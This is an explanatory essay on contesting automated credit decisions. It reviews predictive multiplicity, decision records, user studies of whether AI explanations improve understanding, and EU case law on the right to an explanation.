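P(wrong decision) ≥ the smaller of the share of models that approve and the share that refuse

Either approval or refusal is correct, so when models disagree about an applicant, some of them must be wrong. If 30 of 100 models approve her and 70 refuse her, at least 30 are wrong, so the chance of a wrong decision is at least 30%.

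This evidence is useful but rarely settles a case. The bound cannot exceed 50%, and it does not depend on which decision the person received. If 70 of the 100 models would approve her and the lender happens to use one of the 30 that would refuse her, the bound is again 30%, although her complaint is surely stronger than if most of the models had refused her. Huang and Grote distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn a decision. Predictive multiplicity is normally enough only to trigger a review.

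Some systems have little predictive multiplicity, which is disagreement about individuals among similarly accurate models. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed about individuals far more often than the theoretical minimum. They recommend giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of these models produces. A lender that applied the same rule would approve anyone whom at least one model approved, and would probably have more defaults. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead proposes correcting the models so that they disagree less, while limiting the loss of accuracy.

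### Wrong entries and missing facts

Models A and B both refuse the applicant with the billing error because they use the same false record. Adding more models that use this record would not reveal the error. She needs to see the entry and the result of running the model without it. Freiesleben and colleagues show that if the model's decision on her true file is correct and differs from the refusal, then the refusal is epistemically contestable. The lender could deny that its model is right, but then it would have no basis for having refused her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and to have "what-if" access, which would let them submit a limited number of altered files.

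Sometimes the file is accurate but leaves out something important. A student whose work a program flags as cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A loan applicant with an irregular income might have just signed a three-year contract. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence and treat it as the closest most people can get to the normative level, since nobody can yet observe whether a loan would be repaid. Relying on such evidence also shifts the burden to the applicant, who has to persuade the lender that the contract matters enough to change the decision.

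They support this with a proof that ideal models make no more wrong decisions, on average, when they have more information. If all errors count equally, this holds in general only when the decision threshold is one half. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and 200 applicants each have an 85% chance. It approves them all, and 30 default. New evidence then shows that 100 of them have a 95% chance and the rest 75%. The lender now refuses the second group, 75 of whom would have repaid, and 5 of the first group default, so its errors rise from 30 to 80. The result holds for other thresholds if errors are weighted by how much they matter. A threshold of 80% implies that a default is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, so the weighted total falls from 120 to 95 with the new evidence. More evidence serves the lender's aims, but it can lead the lender to refuse more people who would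 have repaid.

### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, and the information need only be enough to trigger a review. By this standard, counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. "If you had been born here, you would have got the loan" is a strong ground for complaint on its own. On Freiesleben and colleagues' account, the same refusal might be epistemically correct if birthplace does help predict default. They acknowledge that ethical objections can also justify a challenge, but leave those objections to others. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other here, but someone who read only *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* might underrate counterfactuals.

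Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant who would still have failed if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have succeeded as a white man. Someone who checked race and gender separately would miss this combined effect. With five features that an employer must not use, each with two values, there are 31 combinations to check.

A counterfactual can also help a person show that a generally accurate model is wrong about them. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have given him this rating if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much of it. He can use the counterfactual to see which part of the prediction to challenge, but he also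 needs his diagnosis and a fair amount of knowledge about iron to do what Freiesleben and colleagues would call overruling the prediction.

The two papers agree that the safer way to find false entries is to show people their files and ask whether the entries are correct. A counterfactual might mention a false entry by chance, as "with no missed payment" does for the loan applicant. Both papers also support letting people put their own questions to the model. Huang and Grote would add case workers who know the system and can suggest what to ask.

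*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a similar right to test a system with altered inputs and supports it with a survey of 168 legal cases. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while people with none won 1 of 11. These figures are weak evidence of how much access helps. Stewart warns that the cases are not a representative sample, and he coded them alone. He also counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases. The survey is better evidence that access is not always enough. In six cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access and lost anyway because the law shielded the platforms from liability. Besides information, an applicant needs someone who will hear her complaint, a standard for judging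 it, and a lender that will act on the result.

### What the lender has to keep

None of this is possible if the lender no longer knows how it reached the decision. *Record Sufficiency* sets out ten questions that the record of a decision should answer. Their purpose is to let a later reader explain the decision, see what it does and doesn't settle, repeat it and challenge it. For the billing error, a good record might look like this:

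| Question | Answer in the applicant's record |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | The scoring system rated her too risky for this loan |
| Why was the matter open? | Nobody can be certain whether she will repay, and people can dispute the rule |
| What material did the decision use? | Income of €30,000, one credit line, and one missed payment reported by her phone company |
| Who or what decided? | Version 3 of the scoring model, under the head of lending |
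| Which rule applied, and how? | The formula gives 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, and the threshold is 4 |
| What was the result, and how far does it reach? | A refusal of this application only |
| What does it not establish? | That she really missed a payment, or that other lenders should refuse her |
| What must remain true? | The three entries are correct and the rule is in force |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, with the stored model and entries |
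| On what grounds can she challenge it, and where? | A false entry or a misapplied rule, at a named address |

Each question is justified by what the reader cannot do without its answer. Without the third answer, she can check the arithmetic but cannot find the error. Once she has found it, she needs the fifth and ninth answers to show that it changed the result.

*Record Sufficiency* distinguishes the truth of a record from the merits of the decision. The applicant's record can be true even though she paid the bill, because the lender really did rely on an entry that said she had missed a payment. The paper constructs an example in which a system misapplies its own rule, and a careful reader of the record can discover this by repeating the decision. But repeating the applicant's decision would give 2 again, so only someone who knows that she paid can see the mistake. The lender therefore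 has to show her the record as well as keep it.

Someone can fill in all ten boxes on a form without giving useful answers. *Record Sufficiency* also examines 25 public statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content. In 18 of them, no written text explained why the item broke the rule, and one gave the facts of the case as "VIDE", the French for "empty". A language model graded the statements and the author checked its grades, so the exact count is uncertain. Software that only checks whether a box has been filled would have accepted "VIDE", and it would also accept a plausible lie. Someone should therefore compare a sample of the lender's records with records the lender didn't write, such as the phone company's.

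### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Critics doubt that decision-makers owe people all this. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue that in most cases no such right exists. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) reply to Vredenburgh that some decisions have no fixed criteria, because the people deciding have to discover what matters as they go. They argue that requiring true and checkable reasons would make these decisions worse. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify explanations in particular cases. This objection is serious for decisions such as choosing a new research director. It is weaker for a lender, which already knows that it wants to be repaid and whose model works no worse if applicants later see their entries.

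The costs also vary widely. Printing three entries and rescoring one file costs almost nothing. Measuring predictive multiplicity requires training many models, but Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that a simple retraining approach is affordable. The lender can also use the same models for every applicant. Case workers are expensive, but only people who dispute a decision need them. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that automating a decision may be questionable if the firm cannot afford to support challenges to it.

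The worry about trade secrets has some basis. Stewart says that people can test a system without seeing inside it, but enough tests can reveal what is inside. Anyone who knew the loan rule was a weighted sum could recover all three weights by submitting three invented files and reading the scores. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit on the number of queries, which also protects other people's data. The refused applicant needs only one query, in which she submits her own file without the missed payment, and the lender could reply "approved" instead of giving a score. An auditor who needs thousands of queries could work under a duty of confidentiality.

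Gaming, such as raising one's credit limits to improve one's debt ratio, is mainly a problem for recourse. Huang and Grote note that privileged people are better placed to do it. Vredenburgh proposes telling people what actually causes borrowers to repay, rather than which proxies the lender measures. This works only if the lender's score rewards those causes. A challenge to a past decision leaves less room for manipulation, because the applicant has to prove that the record was wrong when the lender used it. Even if she knows that a payment recorded as missed lowered her score by three points, she needs the receipt to show that she made it.

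## Do explanations improve understanding when it is tested?

A letter that lists the right entries is useful to an applicant only if she understands it. Researchers study this by showing people a model's decisions, with or without an explanation, and then testing their understanding. Some explanations help, but many make no measurable difference, and people are poor judges of which ones have helped them.

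### Four measures and the problem of guessing

In forward simulation, a person sees a case and predicts what the model will do with it. A tester might ask what the lender would decide about someone who earns €50,000 and has two missed payments and one credit line. The lender would refuse, because 10 − 6 − 1 = 3. In counterfactual simulation, the person has to change the case so that the decision flips, for example by raising the income to €55,000. In error detection, the person has to say where the model goes wrong. All three test what someone who understands the system should be able to do. The fourth measure is to ask people how well they think they understand it.

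Someone who knows nothing about the lender's rule and guesses "approved" or "refused" for 20 applications will get about 10 right on average, but about six in a hundred such guessers will get 14 or more. So a score of 70% from one person is weak evidence that she understands anything about the rule, although an average of 70% across 100 people would be strong evidence. If the lender refused 16 of the 20 applications, a person who always answered "refused" would score 80%, so careful experimenters use equal numbers of each outcome.

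Guessing matters less when there are more possible answers. With five options, a guesser gets only 20% right. One can put different tests on the same scale with the formula

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 75% on a yes-or-no test into 50%, because a person who knew half the answers and guessed the rest would average 75%.

Common sense can also raise scores. Most people would predict that missed payments count against an applicant without knowing anything about the lender's model. To show that an explanation taught people something, researchers need to compare them with a group that received no explanation, or at least test them beforehand. Several of the experiments below did neither.

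### Apartment prices in New York

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran some of the best-known early experiments, described in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). About 3,800 participants saw models that predicted apartment prices from either two features or eight. Some could see the models' weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The models made identical predictions, so any difference in how people responded came from how the models were presented.

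People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, since people who are busy with the weights may pay less attention to the apartment.

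Forward simulation and error detection measure different things, since the same display improved one and harmed the other. A loan officer who has studied the scoring formula could predict scores well and still fail to notice that a colleague has entered an income of €30,000 in the wrong units.

### Rules or weights?

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two ways of describing a model. One group saw weights, as in the loan formula, another saw rules in the form of a decision tree, and a third saw sometimes one and sometimes the other. Each of the 340 participants first did 40 forward simulations, predicting from six features how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, with feedback after every answer. They then did 40 counterfactual simulations, in which they changed one feature to reverse the network's decision. In the forward task, guessing would score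 50%, and following the explanations perfectly would score 90%, because the explanations agreed with the network in 90% of cases.

People given rules classified 78.7% of the mushrooms and 74.8% of the wines correctly while they could see the tree, but only 63.9% of each from memory. For people given weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. In a separate preliminary study of 24 students, some ignored the exact weights and remembered only whether each feature counted for or against a result. This may explain the difference between the two groups, since that is probably easier to remember than a series of thresholds.

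Neither rules nor weights were better overall. When people could see the explanation, they scored 78.7% with rules and 65.6% with weights on the mushroom data. When they worked from memory, they scored 72.3% with weights and 63.9% with rules on the wine data. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules suited the mushroom data because it contained more non-linear relationships and needed a slightly smaller tree. This may help explain why the earlier comparisons of rules and weights that they review contradict one another.

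Counterfactual simulation was much harder. On wine, people with weights succeeded in 43.6% of trials and people with rules in 26.8%. Rawshan and colleagues' computer model of how participants reasoned suggests that people with rules just repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials, although this was the least successful strategy. A refused applicant who wants to know what would have got her the loan faces a counterfactual task, so a lender should not assume that she can work out the answer from a description of its rule. It would be better to state the answer in the letter.

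The experiment can't show how much the explanations taught people, because every group saw some explanation and participants could also learn from the feedback. The scores also come only from people who passed a comprehension screening after the tutorial. Rawshan and colleagues call the screening straightforward, but 300 of the 640 people who took it (47%) failed and were excluded. Some of them were probably careless, but a lender can't limit its letters to applicants who will read them correctly.

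### Does it help to ask questions?

In a conversation, unlike a letter, people can ask about whatever puzzles them. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, tested whether this improves understanding. In April 2024 they recruited 200 lay users to learn how a model predicted, from census data, whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. One group got all the explanations at once in a report. The other got the same explanations in a chat window by choosing from a list of questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed.

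Before seeing any explanation, participants classified ten people by intuition. They then studied ten cases, predicting the model's output for a slightly altered version of each, and finally predicted its output for the original ten people. The two groups started out about equal, but the interactive group, who could ask questions, did better in the final test than the group given a static report (p = 0.004). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the interactive group had about a 65% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen member of the static group, though many people with the static report still did better than many who could ask questions.

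Mindlin and colleagues based this result on 107 of the 200 recruits. They removed people who rushed, failed attention checks or did not finish. They also removed anyone who justified a final answer by citing "work life balance", a made-up attribute that had no influence on the model. That last check is a sensible way to catch inattentive participants, but it may also have removed people who tried and failed to understand. Everyone received explanations, so the experiment shows that one way of presenting them worked better than another, but not whether either worked better than no explanation. Hase and Bansal had earlier tested people before and after they saw explanations, and found no clear trend for explanations to help.

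The best performers asked more questions, especially about what would happen if a single attribute changed. Asking about particular attributes had a correlation of 0.51 with understanding. Mindlin and colleagues did not assign the questions at random, so this could mean that such questions teach people a lot or that people who learn well tend to ask them.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot built on an OpenAI language model. Their 42 participants, all with work experience in decision-making roles, predicted how many bicycles a rental service would rent out in a given hour. They had help from a readable model and could see a plot of how each feature affected its predictions. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so that it made implausible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals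 in high winds. Half of the participants could ask the chatbot about the plots, and the others had a written list of questions and answers.

The chatbot made no significant difference on any measure. Participants who had it answered 50% of the questions about how the model worked correctly, against 47% for those with the written guide. On questions about where the model went wrong, the figures were 34% and 31%. These scores look low, but the questions had five or six possible answers, so guessing would have produced 20% and 17%. The formula for guessing makes them comparable with the results for rules and weights:

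| Test | Average score | Guessing | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawshan and colleagues: mushrooms, rules in view | 78.7% | 50% | 57% |
| Rawshan and colleagues: mushrooms, weights in view | 65.6% | 50% | 31% |
| Rawshan and colleagues: rules from memory | 63.9% | 50% | 28% |
| Kruschel and colleagues: how the model works, chatbot | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Kruschel and colleagues: how the model works, written guide | 47% | 20% | 34% |
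| Kruschel and colleagues: where the model is wrong, chatbot | 34% | 17% | 21% |
| Kruschel and colleagues: where the model is wrong, written guide | 31% | 17% | 17% |

The correction is rough, because people can often rule out some options without knowing the answer. Still, it shows that 50% on a five-option test can reflect more knowledge than 65.6% on a yes-or-no test. It also suggests that finding a model's errors is harder than learning how it behaves.

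Kruschel and colleagues had about 21 people in each group, so their figures are compatible with the chatbot doing anything from lowering the score on how the model works by about 9 percentage points to raising it by about 15. Given this range, they are too confident in thinking that a larger sample would not change their result much because the differences were so small. They plan a larger study that will include a group with no assistance.

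The results of the two experiments are compatible. In Mindlin and colleagues' study, one group had to read everything at once while the other could take one question at a time. In the bicycle study, both groups could look up what they wanted, and neither used the help much. Perhaps people understand more when they can choose what to find out, and a chatbot adds little if a well-organised page already allows that. That would help lenders, since a page of questions and answers costs less than a chatbot and carries no risk of fabricated answers.

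### Better decisions without better understanding

Many experiments measure whether people make better decisions with an explanation, and treat improvement as a sign of understanding. The bicycle study shows why this inference is risky. Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, and the model's by 121, so they corrected some of its mistakes. Yet they could identify where the model went wrong only about a third of the time. They may have corrected it because they knew that few people cycle in a gale, or because they learned from feedback during practice.

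In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) showed 236 people a model's house price estimates. One of four groups saw only the estimates. The other three each also saw one type of explanation, either scores for how important each feature was, a single counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual. A single counterfactual gives one value that would change the result, and an interval counterfactual gives a range of them. For a loan decision, the first might give an income of €40,000 and the second an income between €40,000 and €60,000.

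Participants first estimated the true price of each house while seeing the model's prediction and the explanation. Only those shown interval counterfactuals did significantly better than the group without explanations. In the next round, a forward simulation, participants saw only the house and had to predict the model's estimate. No group did significantly better than any other.

Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals improve understanding of the model, and count the better price estimates as evidence. But an explanation could also have improved those estimates merely by persuading people to stay close to the model's figure. In a later round, people made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they let the model decide, and the interval group let the model decide more often than the control group. The forward simulation is the better test of understanding,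 and the explanations made no measurable difference there. Röber and colleagues also found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so the claim that intervals are superior to the other two is stronger than the data allow.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications each, and paid a bonus for correct decisions. Some participants had no help. Some saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four explanations: similar past cases, SHAP figures, a rule or counterfactuals. Cau and Spano expected the SHAP figures to help most, but found no significant improvement (p = 0.035), since they required p < 0.01 to account for testing several hypotheses. Counterfactuals narrowly missed the same threshold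 (p = 0.015).

A follow-up analysis suggests that counterfactuals helped mainly when the model was wrong. They raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the model was wrong, but by only 0.03 (0.87 − 0.84) when it was right. If this holds up, it is useful because a loan officer's judgment matters most when the model makes a mistake. But Cau and Spano had not planned this comparison, and each participant saw only three wrong predictions. They also measured whether participants decided correctly, not whether they could predict the model's output, so even a clear improvement would not have shown how well participants understood the model.

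### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. They then asked them to explain step by step how a device works and to rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for how things work than for facts or procedures, perhaps because people who can see a device's parts and use it easily mistake this for knowing how it works.

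Explanations of AI seem likely to produce the same illusion, since they name familiar features and look complete. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for it in people without technical training, interviewing 40 and testing 107 more online with SHAP explanations of individual decisions. As with the zips, people lowered their estimate of how well they understood the model once they had to answer questions about it. Each explanation covered only one case, and people had assembled a general picture from a few of them without noticing the gaps.

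*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. Its 455 participants saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image according to how much they influenced a network's classification. They were 73% confident on average, but their accuracy was 51.4%. They answered yes in 69.6% of the cases where yes was correct and in 66.8% of the cases where it was wrong. If the two kinds of case were equally common, as these figures suggest, someone who ignored the heatmaps and guessed would have scored about 50%.

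The questions may have been too hard for any explanation to help, so this result does not prove that heatmaps are useless. Labarta and colleagues were mainly interested in colour schemes and in people with impaired sight. These participants did about as well as the others but felt less confident, which is a further reason to distrust ratings. A lender that surveyed its customers would conclude that people with poor sight understood its charts less well, when they were only less confident.

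Self-ratings can also miss real improvements. In the dialogue study, the people who could ask questions predicted the model better than the others but did not rate their own understanding any higher. Both the best and the worst performers rated "what if this changed?" explanations the least useful, although the best had used them most. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP figures, even though the counterfactuals helped their decisions at least as much. Effort may partly explain this, since an explanation that makes people think is less pleasant to read but may teach them more. A lender that chose its letters by customer ratings could therefore choose one that teaches customers less.

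### Trust and the decision to appeal

In November 2026, researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced that explanations make people more willing to accept unfavourable rulings from a court that uses AI. The press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes an experiment in which 859 adults in the United Kingdom imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another got an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third got neither.

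On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 for people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 for those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Both averages were still above the middle of the scale, so many of these people still leaned towards an appeal.

Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says such explanations matter partly because they help people understand how AI works. But the results in the press release cover trust, fairness, respect and the intention to appeal, not understanding. Respect was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship. People may have felt respected because the court had made the effort to explain itself, whether or not they understood the explanation. A polite but uninformative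 explanation might have had much the same effect, and researchers could test this by including one in an experiment.

An explanation can give people good reasons not to appeal. Participants quoted in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said that people need an explanation to appeal, and that it may also show them there is no reason to. So a fall in appeals might mean that people understood the ruling and found it sound, or that the explanation had soothed them. Researchers can't tell which from the average, but they could if they gave half of the participants a ruling with a plain factual mistake. If explanations improve understanding, people should appeal less often against sound rulings and more often against mistaken ones. If appeals fell equally for both, the explanation would be harming people with a good case, such as the loan applicant with the billing error.

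Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, studied perceived fairness rather than understanding. People thought human judges fairer than AI ones, but the gap shrank when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret. This is useful to know, because courts have a legitimate interest in being seen as fair. But it is evidence about how people judge a procedure, and doesn't show that they understood the decisions.

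Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to explanations. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, the odds that a participant agreed with the model were about 3.4 times as high when the model displayed high confidence. But participants decided a small, deliberately awkward set of eight applications in which high confidence went with lower accuracy: the model was right about two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. In the house-price study, people with interval counterfactuals trusted the model more often than the control group did, but the difference disappeared when Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten features, because everyone then relied heavily on the model.

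Researchers do not agree on what trust is. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a review by Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux of 83 experimental papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions. Many of the papers defined trust incompletely or not at all, and they shared no common standards for tasks or measures. Two studies that report "more trust" may therefore have found different things.

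### How often do researchers test understanding?

Most research on explanation methods does not involve users. Röber and colleagues cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing ways to generate counterfactuals include any user evaluation. Suh and colleagues state their result for explainable AI as a whole in the title of a 2025 paper, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability With Humans*. The figures differ partly because each depends on which papers count as being about explanation.

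*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications. It excluded 84 (31%) because they had no user study, another 39 because they did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 because their participants lacked the relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical background judging predictions of breast cancer. After further exclusions, 82 remained. The share of all such papers without a user study is probably higher than 31%, because the 274 were found by searching for words like "user" and "experiment".

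A user study may still ask participants only how they feel. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) used a questionnaire about a loan system that included the statement "I understand the process by which the decision was made." Someone who had completely misread the explanation could sincerely agree. Similarly, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) uses ratings of trust and satisfaction to recommend interactive counterfactuals as a promising way to build trustworthy AI.

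Researchers define and measure understanding in so many ways that it is hard to say exactly how many user studies test it. But Mindlin and colleagues found that studies of conversational explanations mostly collect subjective feedback, and Kruschel and colleagues say that most evaluations of explainable AI measure satisfaction or perceived understanding, or use a model so accurate that there are few errors to find. Because ratings track test scores only loosely, much of the published support for explanations is weak evidence that people understood them.

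### From paid participants to refused applicants

The people in these experiments differ from applicants in ways that probably raise their scores. Mindlin and colleagues accepted only native English speakers with an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier online tasks, and Cau and Spano required good English and excluded anyone who failed one of five attention checks. Participants usually got a tutorial and practice cases, whereas an applicant gets one letter and may read it badly or in a second language. The tasks used about six to eleven features. Mindlin and colleagues chose easy ones after 80 computer science students in a trial struggled with medical terms and could not remember numerical thresholds.

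Other differences favour the applicant. She has far more at stake than Cau and Spano's participants, who earned a bonus of £0.12 for each correct answer. She can reread the letter, show it to a friend and take a week over it. Most importantly, she knows her own life and has to spot a false statement about it. None of these experiments tested that task, which may be much easier than predicting how a neural network classifies mushrooms. A score of 34% on error detection therefore does not imply that only a third of applicants would notice a false record of a missed payment.

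Some conclusions should still carry over. The gap between how well people think they understand something and how well they do when tested appears with zips, SHAP figures and heatmaps, and among different kinds of people, so a lender should expect it among applicants too, although its size will vary. People will probably also find it harder to work out what would change a decision than to predict one, because that means reasoning backwards, whatever is at stake. If attentive, paid participants can't use an explanation to predict what a model will do, even with a tutorial, it would be rash to assume that applicants can.

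Rankings of explanation methods are much less likely to carry over. Within a single experiment, rules did better than weights on mushrooms and worse on wine, so these data don't show which would suit a particular lender's customers. The court results may also not hold outside the laboratory. People who imagine losing a case don't face the consequences, and someone who has actually lost her home may be less easily reassured by an explanation, or more desperate for one.

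Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) warns that British courts and agencies are adopting AI faster than anyone is producing independent evidence about its effects on the people they serve. Lenders could help fill this gap cheaply, because they already send letters to everyone they refuse. A lender could choose at random which of two letters each person gets, then ask a few factual questions, such as which entry lowered the score most and what would have changed the decision. It would need replies from about 390 people for each letter to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60%.

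The most informative result would be how many false entries people find and get corrected, which the lender can count without a questionnaire. This would take longer, because if one file in a hundred contains a false entry, 10,000 letters would reach only about 100 people with an error to find. The lender would also have to check a random sample of files itself to tell whether few people complained because the files were accurate or because the letter was unclear.

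## What does the law require people to be told?

The main European and American rules on refused credit regulate what a lender must put in its letters, and most of them require an explanation of which facts counted. None requires the lender to test its letters on readers. A few rules instead require transparency towards professionals. Rules that entitle an applicant to hear why the decision was acceptable are much harder to find.

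### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 prohibits, in principle, decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

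Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require firms that make such decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" without being asked. Article 15 lets people request it. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an "explanation", a word that appears only in the regulation's preamble. Górski reports that some scholars saw only a limited right to be informed. An Amsterdam appeal court held in 2023 that companies had to disclose only the overall weights, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. On that reading, the loan applicant could learn that a missed payment lowers a score by three points, but not that the lender had recorded one for her.

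It was also unclear who owed the information when one company calculated a score and another used it. SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, told a person who asked about a score that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) rejected this defence and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks nearly always refused applicants whose scores were too low.

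The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the bureau would owe no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculates its scores. The court therefore placed the duty on the bureau, which has the information, but left open how much the bureau has to explain.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

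The answer came in February 2025, in a case that began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, but in 2019 a court found that the agency had broken the GDPR.

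Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It had also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the phone company had turned her down based on the agency's assessment. When she tried to enforce the 2019 judgment, the City of Vienna decided that the agency had already told her enough. She appealed to a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the agency should disclose.

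The expert's long list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. A statistician could have used that material to test whether the agency's account was true.

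In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised a genuine right to an explanation of both how the automated system works and the result it produced. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and easily accessible form and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must meet this standard even if its system is complicated.

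The Court also said the Vienna court might find an explanation clear enough if it told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that CK must be able to understand how the agency used her data as well as which data it used, so a list of data types would not be enough.

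The judgment aims to help the decision subject understand the decision. The CJEU reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision or give their view of it unless they understand the reasons that led to it. These are motivating reasons, though the term applies only loosely to a model. The Court did not require the agency to show that its reasons were good.

Because the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", its faithfulness to the model is a legal matter. A LIME explanation that fits the model badly would be hard to defend under this wording, so a counterfactual the lender has tested on its own model is safer.

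However, CK did not obtain a general right to everything the expert thought she needed to check the agency's account. This is a real weakness, since the agency had already sent her a score that contradicted its assessment. The Court partly remedied this by allowing her to obtain the credit profile the agency had really used and an explanation of why it differed from the result she had received. Applicants who don't notice a contradiction depend on a regulator or court to find it. These bodies have some power to act. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

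### A notice for the refused applicant

Suppose the loan applicant asks her lender for an explanation under this judgment. It might send her the following notice:

> We refused your loan application. A computer program made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The program used three facts: your income of €30,000, which you gave us; one open credit line, which your bank reported; and one missed payment, which your phone company reported. A higher income raises an applicant's score, while missed payments and open credit lines lower it. You scored 2, and we lend to applicants who score at least 4. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 5 and we would have approved the loan. With the missed payment on your file, you would have needed an income of €40,000. Closing your credit line would not have been enough by itself. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with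 the decision for another reason, you can write to our lending team at the address above. A member of staff who has the power to change the decision will consider what you send.

The second paragraph describes which data the program used and, in general terms, how it used them. The third lists the changes that would have altered the result. The invitation to write reflects Article 22. The sources of the entries are included because Article 15 also entitles people to whatever the firm knows about where it got their data.

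If a lender told the applicant only that she would have passed with an income of €40,000, it would probably fall short of what the judgment requires, because she could not tell that the lender had used a missed payment. The CJEU also noted that people have a separate right to see their data and check that it is correct. For a billing error, this older and simpler right matters at least as much as the explanation.

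The notice leaves out the weights, although the formula has only three and the lender could add them without making the notice harder to understand. It also gives no evidence that applicants who score below 4 often fail to repay, and no argument that one missed payment should outweigh €10,000 of income. If the applicant accepts the facts but thinks the rule is unfair, she can tell from the notice what to challenge, but not how the lender justifies the rule.

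### Can a company plead a trade secret?

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it owed CK nothing more because its method was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the relevant trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. The GDPR's preamble protects such secrets but adds that this protection should not lead a company to refuse all information.

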